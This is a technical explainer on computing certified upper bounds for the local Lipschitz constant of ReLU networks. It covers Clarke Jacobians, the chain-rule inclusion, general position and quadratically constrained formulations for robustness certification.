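# Certifying the local Lipschitz constant of ReLU networks by optimising over their subdifferential

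## Sensitivity of a ReLU network and what it means to certify it

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, two inputs that lie 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.3 apart. For a neural network that classifies images, the constant limits how far a small change to the pixels can move the network's scores, and so helps determine whether that change can alter the label. A certificate of robustness is a proof, for one network and one input, that no change below a stated size alters the label. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant supplies such a proof. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) lists other uses for the constant, including studying how well classifiers generalise to new data and checking that a model treats similar people similarly.

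### The network and its slopes

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. In the notation of Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, the input is a vector x₀, and hidden layer i computes

xᵢ = ReLU(Aᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

The matrix Aᵢ holds the layer's weights and the vector bᵢ holds its biases, which are all constant after training. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, applies the function max(0, z) to each entry z separately. Each entry belongs to one neuron and is called that neuron's pre-activation. After the last hidden layer, m, the score of class k is a weighted sum cₖᵀxₘ. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

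The ReLU has slope 1 where z is positive and slope 0 where z is negative. At z = 0 its graph has a kink, and every number from 0 to 1 is an admissible slope. Write u for the vector of slopes in a layer. With one hidden layer, the chain rule gives the gradient of a score as Aᵀdiag(u)c, where diag(u) is the diagonal matrix of these slopes. Each further layer adds a weight matrix and a set of slopes to the product. As the network's input changes, neurons switch on and off, and the gradient jumps from one constant value to another.

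### Norms and the Lipschitz constant

A norm measures the size of a vector. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, the ℓ₂ norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute entries. Chen and colleagues concentrate on ℓ∞, which they regard as the most interesting case for robustness. A perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε can change every pixel by up to ε.

The local Lipschitz constant of a score f over a region is the smallest L such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two inputs x and y in the region. The constant is global when the region is the whole input space. Computing either constant from gradients requires the dual norm ‖g‖∗, which is the largest value of tᵀg over all vectors t of norm at most 1. If g is the gradient at an input, ‖g‖∗ is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves from there at unit speed. For the gradient (3, −4) and perturbations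 of ℓ∞ size 1, the worst choice is t = (1, −1), which gives a dual norm of 7. Under ℓ₂ the dual norm is 5, and under ℓ₁ it is 4, because the whole perturbation then goes into the steeper coordinate.

For a smooth function on a convex region, the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest dual norm of the gradient in the region. ReLU networks have kinks, but the same result holds for them if we replace the gradient with the Clarke Jacobian, a set built from the gradients at nearby smooth points.

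A ReLU network's local Lipschitz constant can be smaller than its global one, even for a single neuron. Let f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero up to x = 0.5 and has slope 2 beyond it. The local constant is 0 over the interval from 0 to 0.4, but over the interval from 0 to 1 it is 2, the same as the global constant. In experiments on deep networks, the certified local bounds from the method in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) were substantially tighter than global bounds and, in small regions, close to the exact constant.

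Some definitions of the local Lipschitz constant hold one of the two inputs fixed. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) works out this variant for a single ReLU by cases. With the fixed input at −1 and the other varying up to 1, the output rises by at most 1 over a distance of 2, so the constant is 1/2. If both inputs can vary over the same range, the constant is 1, because both can be positive. The fixed-input constant is never larger than the two-input constant, and it is enough for a guarantee about one image. A search for the largest gradient yields the two-input constant.

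### The margin test

Suppose a digit classifier scores an image 4.0 for "3" and 2.8 for "8", so the margin between the two scores is 1.2. Let L be an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant of this score difference over all images within ε of the original. A perturbation of size at most ε can then change the difference by at most εL, so if the margin exceeds εL, "3" still scores higher than "8" everywhere in the region. With ε = 0.1 and L = 8, εL is 0.8, which is below the margin of 1.2. If the same test also succeeds against the other eight digits, the classifier is certified to predict "3" for every image in the region.

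The certificate extends only to radius 0.1, not to 1.2/8 = 0.15, because L is valid only inside the region for which it was computed. With a bound of 20, the test would have failed at 0.1 and succeeded only below 0.06. A loose bound can therefore make the test fail where a tighter one would let it succeed, but it never leads to a false certificate. A failed test doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the steepest part of the region may lie somewhere that no label-changing path needs to cross.

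It is better to bound the score difference directly than to use a single Lipschitz constant K for the whole vector of scores. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives the condition for using K. The margin has to exceed 2^(1−1/p)·K·ε when both input and output use the ℓₚ norm, which means a factor of √2 for ℓ₂ and 2 for ℓ∞. The Lipschitz constant of a score difference is at most that factor times K, and can be much smaller.

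Computing a separate bound around every image takes a lot of computation. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues instead bound each score difference once, over a ball of radius 2 around the all-zero image. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so this ball contains every test image and its perturbations, and a bound that holds over the ball also holds over any region inside it. For a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, the test certified 98.80% of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.01 and 67.63% at ε = 0.1.

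### Why sampled gradients certify nothing

Evaluating the gradient at many random inputs and keeping the largest norm gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the true maximum is at least as large as any sampled value. The margin test requires an upper bound, so this estimate is not enough to certify the network.

A network with two neurons is enough to go wrong. Let the score difference be

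g(x) = 100·ReLU(x − 0.50) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.51) − 0.5,

with a negative value meaning class A and a positive one class B. The function is flat at −0.5, climbs with slope 100 between 0.50 and 0.51, and is flat again at 0.5. At x = 0.45 the network answers A. Within ε = 0.1 of that input the ramp fills 5% of the interval, so 20 uniform samples all miss it about 36% of the time. Every sampled slope is then 0, and the margin test passes with L = 0. Yet the input 0.55 lies inside the interval and gets the answer B.

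*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) makes this argument against CLEVER, which fits a statistical distribution to sampled gradient norms and extrapolates to their maximum. Its counterexample is an ordinary network whose inputs first pass through a staircase function that rounds them to one of 255 levels per unit. A true staircase has jumps and no finite Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient arbitrarily small, while the network remains as easy to attack as before. He writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Users can't detect this error from the score, because a misjudged network can get the same good score as a robust one.

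*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the raw scores, before any saturating output function can flatten the gradient, and that with a large number of random samples it is likely to escape a region of masked gradients. Both points are reasonable defences of CLEVER as an estimator, but they do not answer the objection, because escape is not guaranteed and a ReLU network can contain arbitrarily narrow ramps that the samples miss.

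Measured errors on ordinary trained networks are large too. Jordan and Dimakis computed exact constants for small networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s. On average, the largest sampled gradient was 42% below the exact constant, and CLEVER's estimate was 37% below it. On networks for a synthetic dataset, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high, so even the direction of its error is unpredictable. In the digit example above, if the true constant were 15, an estimate 42% too low would be 8.7. At ε = 0.1, the test would pass because 0.87 is below the margin of 1.2, but it should fail because the correct figure is 1.5.

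Sampling is still useful for checking upper bounds. Chen and colleagues evaluate the gradient at 50,000 random points, and a valid upper bound can't be smaller than the largest gradient norm they find. For one score of their trained MNIST network, over a ball of radius 0.1, sampling gave 8.20 and their best upper bound was 12.70, so the true constant lies between the two.

### Local optima and relaxations

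A more systematic approach is to formulate the search for the largest gradient as an optimisation problem. For one hidden layer, the problem is to maximise tᵀAᵀdiag(u)c over inputs x in the region, vectors t of norm at most 1, and slopes u that agree with the signs of the pre-activations at x. The vector t comes from the definition of the dual norm. The problem is nonconvex because the objective multiplies entries of t by entries of u, and the slopes jump between 0 and 1 as x moves. It can therefore have many local maxima with different values.

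Most optimisation routines climb from a starting point until they reach a local optimum, where no nearby point is better. In the ramp example, every input on the flat stretches is a local optimum, because the slope is 0 there and at all neighbouring inputs. A routine that starts at 0.45 stops at once and returns 0, although the correct answer is 100. Such a routine returns the gradient at some actual input, so its value is only a lower bound and is no more useful to the margin test than a random sample. Even if the routine reaches the global maximum, its output does not prove that no higher value exists. The central difficulty of certifying a network by maximising its gradient is that the solutions that are easy to find err on the unsafe side, by underestimating the Lipschitz constant, even when the formulation is exact.

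One remedy is to solve the problem to global optimality. A solver that does this tracks the value of the best solution found so far and a proven upper bound on the value of any solution. The upper bound holds at every stage, so Jordan and Dimakis can stop their exact solver early and still have a valid certificate.

The other remedy is relaxation. A relaxation replaces the set of permitted solutions by a larger one on which the maximum is easier to find, usually a convex problem, where every local optimum is global. Enlarging the set can only raise the maximum, since all the old solutions remain available. The relaxed maximum is therefore an upper bound on the original one. Take the function

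f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(−x − 0.5),

whose slope is u₁ + u₂. The first neuron is on only when x exceeds 0.5 and the second only when x is below −0.5, so the slope never exceeds 1. Now let each of u₁ and u₂ be any number between 0 and 1, whatever the input. The maximum rises to 2, at a combination of slopes that no input produces. That value is valid but twice too large. Over the region from −0.4 to 0.4, where both neurons are off, the true constant is 0 and the relaxed value is still 2.

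How much a given relaxation overestimates the true maximum is usually unknown, because the true maximum could not be computed. However, *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) derives a test from the dual of its convex problem that can sometimes confirm that the upper bound is exact.

### The product of the layers' norms

The crudest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the operator norms of its weight matrices. It follows because the Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their individual constants. A ReLU has constant 1, and a weight matrix's constant is its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound is global, and computing it requires no optimisation over inputs.

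For the two-neuron function f above, the hidden layer has weights 1 and −1. An input change of size 1 moves each pre-activation by 1, so this layer has norm 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. The output layer also has weights 1 and −1, and it has norm 2 because changes of size 1 in both neurons can move its sum by 2. The product of the layer norms is therefore 2, while the true constant is 1. If the output weights become 1 and 1, the slope of the function is u₁ − u₂, and letting u₁ and u₂ range freely over [0, 1] gives the correct constant of 1. The product is still 2 because the norms don't account for signs cancelling between layers. The gap grows with depth. Ten copies of the original f in sequence have a global constant of 1 but a product bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

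Chen and colleagues call this bound extremely loose. Jordan and Dimakis found that it exceeded the exact constant by 213% on the networks for 1s and 7s and by 997% on the synthetic ones, although their version includes an extra factor of the square root of the input dimension to convert between norms.

### How the estimation methods divide

Luo and colleagues sort existing methods into six groups, which differ in what they compute and in whether the result can be used in a margin test.

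| Group | What it computes | Use in a margin test |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | The ℓ₂ norm of one layer's weight matrix, by repeated multiplication | Ingredient of the product bound |
| Extreme value theory (CLEVER) | A statistical extrapolation from sampled gradients | None |
| Derivative bound propagation (Fast-Lip) | Ranges for the pre-activations in a region, then ranges for the gradient's entries | Local upper bound |
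| Spectral alignment (SeqLip) | The product bound, corrected for how the main directions of adjacent layers line up | Disputed |
| Convex relaxation (LipSDP) | The maximum of a relaxed problem | Upper bound |
| Mixed-integer programming (LipMIP) | The exact maximum, with on/off slopes as integer variables | Exact value, or an upper bound if relaxed or stopped early |

Power iteration approaches a matrix norm from below, so a product of unconverged estimates is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. Luo and colleagues count SeqLip among the certified global bounds, but Jordan and Dimakis label it a heuristic, so anyone who wants a certificate from it has to check what a given implementation computes. Stronger guarantees generally take more computation. Luo and colleagues judge that convex relaxations and mixed-integer programs need considerably more of it than the other groups of methods, and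 find that the exact method is limited to small networks.

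## Proofs that the largest subgradient bounds the Lipschitz constant

A search for the largest gradient certifies a network only if its result can't be smaller than the true local Lipschitz constant. For a smooth function the proof takes a few lines. Pick two inputs x and y in a convex region and move from x to y along the straight segment between them. Adding up the rate of change on the way gives

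f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + t(y − x))ᵀ(y − x) dt.

The integrand is at most ‖∇f‖∗‖y − x‖ by the definition of the dual norm. If M is the largest value of ‖∇f‖∗ in the region, then |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ M‖y − x‖. M is the smallest constant for which this holds, because a short enough step from the steepest point, in the direction where f changes fastest, changes the output at a rate arbitrarily close to M.

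The region has to be convex so that it contains the segment between any two of its points. For example, the function f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 up to x = −1, rises with slope 1 to the value 2 at x = 1, and is constant afterwards. On the union of (−2, −1) and (1, 2), its gradient is 0 everywhere, but its Lipschitz constant is 1 because inputs just below −1 and just above 1 are about 2 apart and their outputs differ by 2.

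A ReLU network generally has no gradient where a neuron's pre-activation is zero. Crossing such a kink at a single point does not affect the integral above, but a segment can also run along a kink. For example, ReLU(x₁) + x₂ rises by 1 between (0, 0) and (0, 1) but has no gradient anywhere on that segment, so the integral is undefined.

Shifting the segment sideways fixes this. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function has a gradient everywhere except on a set of volume zero, so almost every parallel copy of the segment meets that set only in a set of length zero. The integral is valid on those copies. Some of them lie arbitrarily close to the original segment, so the inequality holds there too by continuity. In the example, shifting the segment 0.001 to the right puts it where the gradient is (1, 1), and the integral gives the correct rise of 1.

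### The Clarke Jacobian

The sideways shift uses gradients near the kink because f has no gradient on it. The Clarke Jacobian, which Frank Clarke introduced in 1975, makes this idea precise. When a sequence of inputs converges to x and f has a gradient at each of them, those gradients may converge to a limit. The Clarke Jacobian at x is the convex hull of all such limits, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. Where f is smooth, it contains only the ordinary gradient. If f has several outputs, Jacobian matrices replace the gradients.

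For the ReLU, the construction gives the subdifferential {0} for negative z, {1} for positive z, and [0, 1] at z = 0. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves that for any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, including every ReLU network, the Clarke Jacobian at a boundary point is the convex hull of the gradients of the pieces that meet there.

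Jordan and Dimakis use this set to extend the smooth result. Let f be Lipschitz on an open set X, and choose any norm for the inputs and any norm for the outputs. Their theorem states that

L(f, X) = sup ‖J‖, over all J in the Clarke Jacobian of f at x and all x in X.

Here ‖J‖ is the operator norm of J induced by the norms chosen for the inputs and outputs. If the network has a single output, ‖J‖ is the dual norm of the gradient. Earlier versions of this result covered only smooth functions with a single output.

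Including the averages doesn't raise the supremum, because a norm is convex and so takes its largest value over a convex hull at a corner. Every corner is a limit of ordinary gradients, so we could leave out the kinks and get the same supremum.

The theorem requires the set to be convex and open. Jordan and Dimakis state it for any open set, but their proof integrates along the segment from x to y, which can leave a non-convex set, and the two-interval example above is a counterexample. Chen and colleagues include convexity in their statement, and the balls and boxes around an image satisfy it. Openness matters because the Clarke Jacobian at a boundary point also includes gradients from outside the set. On the closed interval [−1, 0], the ReLU has Lipschitz constant 0, but its Clarke Jacobian at 0 contains the slope 1. For a closed ball, the formula therefore still gives a valid upper bound,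 though it may be too large.

### When the chain rule leaves the Clarke Jacobian

Limits of gradients can't be optimised over directly, so we need a formula. The obvious one is the chain rule, which multiplies the weight matrices and slopes as before and lets every neuron whose pre-activation is zero have any slope in [0, 1]. The chain rule is an equation for smooth functions, but for functions with kinks it is generally only an inclusion, as *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) explains. The convex hull of the chain-rule gradients contains the Clarke Jacobian and may be larger. The paper's simplest example is |x| − |x|, which is zero everywhere and has derivative 0. Each |x| has subdifferential [−1, 1] at the origin, and subtracting one set from the other gives [−2, 2].

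The error can change the answer to the maximisation. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, write the function f(x) = x − 1 as

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x).

This function has slope 1 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Let u₁ and u₂ be the slopes of the two neurons. The minus signs inside and outside the second neuron cancel, so the chain rule gives u₁ + u₂.

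| Slopes (u₁, u₂) | Chain-rule result | Inputs that allow these slopes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | x ≥ 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | x ≤ 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | x = 1 only |
| (0, 0) | 0 | x = 1 only |

At x = 1 both pre-activations are zero, and the chain rule lets the two slopes vary independently, even though each neuron switches on exactly where the other switches off. The resulting maximum over all inputs is 2, twice the true constant. The interval relaxation, which lets both slopes range over [0, 1] at every input, also gives 2. The exact slope constraints do not improve the bound for this network because each one relates a neuron's slope only to that neuron's pre-activation, not to the other neuron.

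Automatic differentiation software produces the same error. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a derivative of 2 at x = 0 instead of 1. The same convention applied to the x − 1 network gives a derivative of 0 at x = 1. A derivative computed at a kink can therefore be too large or too small.

### Why the chain-rule bound is never too small

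Lemma 1 of Chen and colleagues states that, on a convex region, the largest dual norm among all chain-rule gradients is "a Lipschitz constant" of the score. This bound is therefore never too small, but it may be larger than necessary.

The proof uses conservative fields, a concept from *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019). A rule that assigns a set of candidate gradients to every input is conservative for f if, along any reasonably regular path, at almost every moment, every candidate gives the correct rate of change of f in the direction of travel. Candidates at the same input can still differ in other directions. The subdifferential of ReLU is conservative for ReLU, and the chain rule preserves this property. The chain-rule gradients of the whole network can therefore replace ∇f in the integral, and the rest of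 the proof for smooth functions is unchanged.

For ReLU networks we can check this directly. Along a segment, every pre-activation is a piecewise linear function of the position t. Except at finitely many t, each pre-activation stays positive, negative or exactly zero near t. If it stays positive or negative, the neuron's slope is fixed. If it stays at zero, its rate of change is 0, and multiplying by any choice of slope still gives the correct value, 0. In the x − 1 example, the segment from 0 to 2 passes through x = 1 at a single value of t, so the incorrect values there do not affect the integral.

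At a kink, the subdifferential contains every slope in [0, 1], but Chen and colleagues allow only 0 and 1. Sbihi and colleagues prove that this restriction doesn't change the maximum norm. The norm is a convex function of each slope when the others are fixed, so each slope in turn can be moved to one end of the interval without lowering the norm. The polynomial constraints in the next section rely on this step.

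The anonymous area chair for Chen and colleagues' NeurIPS paper gave a shorter proof in the reviews, starting from the Clarke Jacobian. Its element of largest norm is at a corner of the convex hull, and true gradients at nearby inputs come arbitrarily close to that corner. The area chair wrote that "what we choose at the nondifferentiability does not matter", because it is enough to maximise over inputs where the network has a gradient.

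Chen and colleagues accepted the argument for ReLU networks but pointed out its hidden assumption that multiplying gradients that are correct almost everywhere gives a product that is correct almost everywhere. In their counterexample, the first function sends x to the pair (x, x), and the second returns the larger of the two numbers. Together they return x, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The maximum has no gradient where its two inputs are equal, so we can assign it the value (0, 0) there. That choice affects only a line in the plane, which has zero area. But the first function sends every x to that line, so the chain rule gives 0 everywhere and the computed constant is 0. This error is unsafe because it underestimates the true constant, and it matters in practice because many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which take the maximum over groups of neurons.

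ReLU networks avoid this problem because each kink depends on a single number. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves, by induction over the layers, that a ReLU network's chain-rule Jacobian equals its true Jacobian at almost every input. If a pre-activation is zero on a set of positive volume, its gradient is also zero almost everywhere on that set, so the arbitrary slope assigned to the ReLU at zero is again multiplied by zero. This result completes the area chair's argument.

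The remark that the choice of slope at a kink doesn't matter is correct about the bound's validity, since extra candidates can only raise the maximum. But the bound can be loose if the optimiser may choose chain-rule slopes freely at kinks. For a network that computes x − 1, it gives 2, while the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

### General position

Jordan and Dimakis give a condition under which choosing the slopes freely causes no error. They define a neuron's kernel as the set of inputs at which its pre-activation is zero. A kernel is a hyperplane in the first layer, and in deeper layers it bends wherever it crosses the kernel of an earlier neuron. A network with d inputs is in general position if, for every set of k neurons, the kernels intersect in a finite union of polytopes of dimension d − k. With two inputs, each kernel is then a line that may bend, two kernels meet only at isolated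 points, and three never meet. The x − 1 network is not in general position, because with one input no two kernels may share a point, and both of its kernels consist of the point 1.

Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for a network in general position, the chain rule yields exactly the Clarke Jacobian at every input. They show that if an input lies on exactly k kernels, then 2ᵏ linear regions of the network meet there, one for each way of switching the k neurons on and off. By induction, the neurons other than the deepest divide the neighbourhood into 2ᵏ⁻¹ regions, and general position forces the deepest neuron's kernel to cut each region in two. Every choice of zeros and ones for the slopes is therefore the true pattern at some inputs arbitrarily close by, so the gradient it gives is a true gradient. Fractional slopes only produce averages of these gradients. In the earlier example, general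 position would require all four patterns to occur near x = 1, but only two do, and the value 2 comes from the missing pattern (1, 1).

For networks with more than one hidden layer, the claimed equality of the two sets is slightly too strong. The function

ReLU(x₂ + 2ReLU(x₁)) − ReLU(x₁)

has four regions that meet at the origin, with gradients (0, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The midpoint of (−1, 0) and (0, 1) is (−1/2, 1/2), which belongs to the Clarke Jacobian. The chain rule gives (u₁(2u₂ − 1), u₂), and when u₂ = 1/2 the first entry is always 0, so no choice of slopes yields this midpoint. The Lipschitz constant is unaffected, because the two sets have the same corners and the largest norm occurs at a corner.

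For a fixed architecture, the weights and biases that violate general position form a set of volume zero in parameter space. Jordan and Dimakis prove this by adding one neuron at a time. The kernels of the existing neurons and their intersections consist of finitely many flat pieces. A new neuron breaks general position only if its kernel contains one of these pieces, and almost any change to its bias moves the kernel off the piece. A network whose parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution is therefore in general position with probability one.

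Proving that a particular trained network is in general position is a separate problem. One reviewer of Jordan and Dimakis objected that the paper gives no test for general position, and suggested that users might have to add random noise to the weights to achieve it, which could reduce accuracy. Noise can also change the Lipschitz constant itself. For example, it could change the second neuron of the x − 1 network to ReLU(1 + δ − x). For any positive δ, however small, both neurons are on between 1 and 1 + δ, and the true Lipschitz constant jumps from 1 to 2. For negative δ, both are off between 1 + δ and 1, and the constant stays at 1. A certificate for the perturbed network therefore does not automatically hold for the original.

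### A lower and an upper value

Sbihi and colleagues bound the true Lipschitz constant above and below by the optimal values of two problems that differ only in how they treat inputs on a kink. An activation pattern σ assigns 1 (on) or 0 (off) to every hidden neuron. Let N(σ) be the norm of the chain-rule product with these values as the ReLU slopes, and let θ be a neuron's pre-activation at the input x.

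- The lower value is the largest N(σ) for which some input in the region satisfies (σ − 1/2)θ > 0 at every neuron. The inputs that satisfy these strict inequalities form an open activation region, on which the network is linear.
- The upper value is the largest N(σ) when the inequalities need only hold as (σ − 1/2)θ ≥ 0. A neuron with θ = 0 may then take either slope.

The lower value is at most the true constant because the network has an actual gradient of norm N(σ) on each open activation region. The proofs above show that the upper value is at least the true constant. If the kernels together have volume zero, the lower value equals the true constant, and in general position all three values are equal. For x − 1, the lower value and the true constant are both 1, while the upper value is 2.

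The lower value is exact under the weaker condition, but computing it requires strict inequalities, which optimisation solvers can't handle. Sbihi and colleagues therefore require (σ − 1/2)θ ≥ ε for a small positive ε. As ε shrinks, the result rises in steps until it reaches the lower value, but nobody knows in advance how small ε must be. The earlier two-neuron ramp, for example, climbs with slope 100 between x = 0.50 and x = 0.51. Halfway up, at x = 0.505, the pre-activations x − 0.50 and x − 0.51 are 0.005 and −0.005, so the pattern for the ramp is admissible only if ε is at most 0.0025. With ε = 0.01, the problem has the answer 0 instead of 100. A problem with positive ε can therefore miss a narrow region, as sampling can, so its result is only a lower bound.

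The margin test requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. LipMIP, the exact solver of Jordan and Dimakis, also allows a ReLU to have slope 0 or 1 when its input is zero. If the network is not in general position, LipMIP's optimum is therefore still a valid upper bound, but it may exceed the true constant.

### Duplicated, mirrored and pruned neurons

The result about almost all parameters doesn't cover networks whose structure makes kernels coincide. Two copies of the same neuron have the same kernel, and so do two neurons whose weights and biases are negatives of each other. If pruning sets a neuron's incoming weights and bias to zero, its pre-activation is zero at every input, so its kernel is the entire input space. All these cases violate general position, but they don't all affect the bound, as the following functions of one variable show over the whole real line.

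| Network | Structure | Lower value | True constant | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(x) | Duplicates, equal output signs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | Duplicates, opposite output signs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | Mirrored, equal output signs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | Mirrored, opposite output signs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(0·x + 0) | One neuron pruned to zero | None | 1 | 1 |

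The pruned neuron leaves the upper value correct, since its slope multiplies zero weights. But its pre-activation is zero for every input, so there are no open activation regions and the lower problem has no solution. Deleting the neuron fixes this. If pruning leaves a nonzero bias, the pre-activation is a nonzero constant, so its kernel is empty and this failure doesn't occur.

The output signs matter because of a condition that Tian and So call the span qualification, under which the chain rule is exact. They prove this for the derivatives of a two-layer network's training loss with respect to its weights. The result carries over to a score of a network with one hidden layer, because the score has the same form as a function of the input, with weight vectors in place of data points. At a given input, the neurons whose pre-activation is zero form two groups, one with positive output weights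 and one with negative. The condition holds if the spans of the two groups' weight vectors share only the zero vector, so it holds automatically when all the output weights have the same sign. General position implies the condition but is not necessary for it, as an example from Tian and So shows. Checking the condition at one input is routine linear algebra, but certifying a whole region would require checking it wherever kernels with opposite output signs meet.

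Networks without biases are the worst case for the upper value. At the all-zero input, all pre-activations are zero, so the exact slope constraints permit every combination of slopes. Over any region containing this input, the upper value therefore equals that of the interval relaxation. If the network has more neurons than inputs, it can't be in general position, and this value may be well above the true constant. The lower value is easier to find for these networks when the region is the whole input space. Sbihi and colleagues show that every positive ε then gives the same result, because multiplying an input by a large number scales all its pre-activations by the same factor and leaves the pattern unchanged.

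## Writing the ReLU subdifferential as exact constraints

A solver can use the rule "slope 1 if the neuron is on, slope 0 if it is off" only as equations and inequalities. Chen and colleagues write it with polynomials of degree 2. Maximising the gradient's dual norm under these constraints gives the previous section's upper value, which is never below the true Lipschitz constant and equals it for networks in general position.

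### One neuron

Let z be a neuron's pre-activation and y its output. Then y = max(0, z) holds exactly when

y(y − z) = 0, y ≥ z, y ≥ 0.

The equation leaves two candidates, 0 and z, and the inequalities select the larger one. The neuron's slope u satisfies

u(u − 1) = 0, (u − 1/2)z ≥ 0.

Here the equation limits the slope u to 0 or 1. Subtracting 1/2 turns these values into −1/2 and 1/2, so the inequality rules out any u for which u − 1/2 and z have opposite signs. Any number strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 1/2. The table checks the three cases, using 3 and −3 to stand for any positive and any negative number.

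| z | Output y | Slope u |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Candidates 0 and 3; y ≥ 3 leaves y = 3 | u = 0 gives −1.5 and fails; u = 1 gives 1.5 |
| −3 | Candidates 0 and −3; y ≥ 0 leaves y = 0 | u = 0 gives 1.5; u = 1 gives −1.5 and fails |
| 0 | Only y = 0 | Both give 0, so u can be 0 or 1 |

Earlier work on robustness certification already used the constraints for y. Chen and colleagues present those for u as their own contribution.

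### One hidden layer

For one hidden layer, the objective is the same as in the first section, where an extra vector t of norm at most 1 expresses the dual norm. For the ℓ∞ norm, ‖t‖ ≤ 1 means that every entry satisfies tⱼ² ≤ 1.

Polynomial inequalities can also describe the input region. For the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x̄, each pixel xⱼ must satisfy (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ + ε)(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ − ε) ≤ 0. This holds exactly when xⱼ lies between x̄ⱼ − ε and x̄ⱼ + ε, inclusive, because outside that interval both factors have the same sign and their product is positive.

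The complete problem is to maximise

tᵀAᵀdiag(u)c

over x, u and t, subject to

- uᵢ(uᵢ − 1) = 0 and (uᵢ − 1/2)(Ax + b)ᵢ ≥ 0 for every neuron i,
- tⱼ² ≤ 1 and (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ + ε)(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ − ε) ≤ 0 for every input coordinate j.

The neurons' outputs don't appear in the problem, because no later neuron depends on them. The objective and all the constraints have degree at most 2, so the problem is a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP). For the MNIST network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, the QCQP has 2,068 variables. Chen and colleagues add the 500 pre-activations z as variables, along with the constraint z = Ax + b. Each slope constraint then involves only uᵢ and zᵢ, and their semidefinite relaxation exploits this structure.

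Using another norm changes only the constraint on t. For the Euclidean norm, the constraint is the single inequality Σtⱼ² ≤ 1. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) point out in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* that for the ℓₚ norm, with p any positive even integer, it is Σtⱼᵖ ≤ 1.

### Two neurons that are never on together

The function

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)

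on the interval [−2, 2] is small enough to solve by hand. It rises with slope 1 from −2 to −1, stays at 0 until x = 1, and then rises with slope 1 again. Its Lipschitz constant on the interval is 1.

The hidden weights are 1 and −1, both biases are −1, and the output weights are 1 and −1. The gradient is u₁ + u₂, as it was for the x − 1 network in the previous section, so the objective is t(u₁ + u₂). The maximum is at t = 1, so we only need to find the largest value of u₁ + u₂.

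| Input | Pre-activations (x − 1, −x − 1) | Admissible slopes (u₁, u₂) | Largest u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 ≤ x < −1 | negative, positive | (0, 1) | 1 |
| x = −1 | −2, 0 | (0, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 |
| −1 < x < 1 | negative, negative | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x = 1 | 0, −2 | (0, 0) or (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 < x ≤ 2 | positive, negative | (1, 0) | 1 |

The exact constraints therefore give 1, the true constant. We can also rule out the pair (1, 1) algebraically, without searching over x. If both slopes are 1, the inequalities become (x − 1)/2 ≥ 0 and (−x − 1)/2 ≥ 0. Adding them gives −1 ≥ 0, which is false.

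The same constraints gave 2 for the x − 1 network because both of its neurons switch at the same input. Here the neurons switch at 1 and −1, the network is in general position, and no input admits both slopes.

### Several hidden layers

In a deeper network, the pre-activations of the second layer depend on the outputs of the first, so the problem needs the constraints for y as well. For m hidden layers, Chen and colleagues maximise

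tᵀA₁ᵀdiag(u₁)A₂ᵀdiag(u₂)⋯Aₘᵀdiag(uₘ)c.

Every layer i has slope constraints with the pre-activation Aᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ. Every layer except the last also has the output constraints

xᵢ(xᵢ − Aᵢxᵢ₋₁ − bᵢ) = 0, xᵢ ≥ 0, xᵢ ≥ Aᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ,

which apply to each neuron separately.

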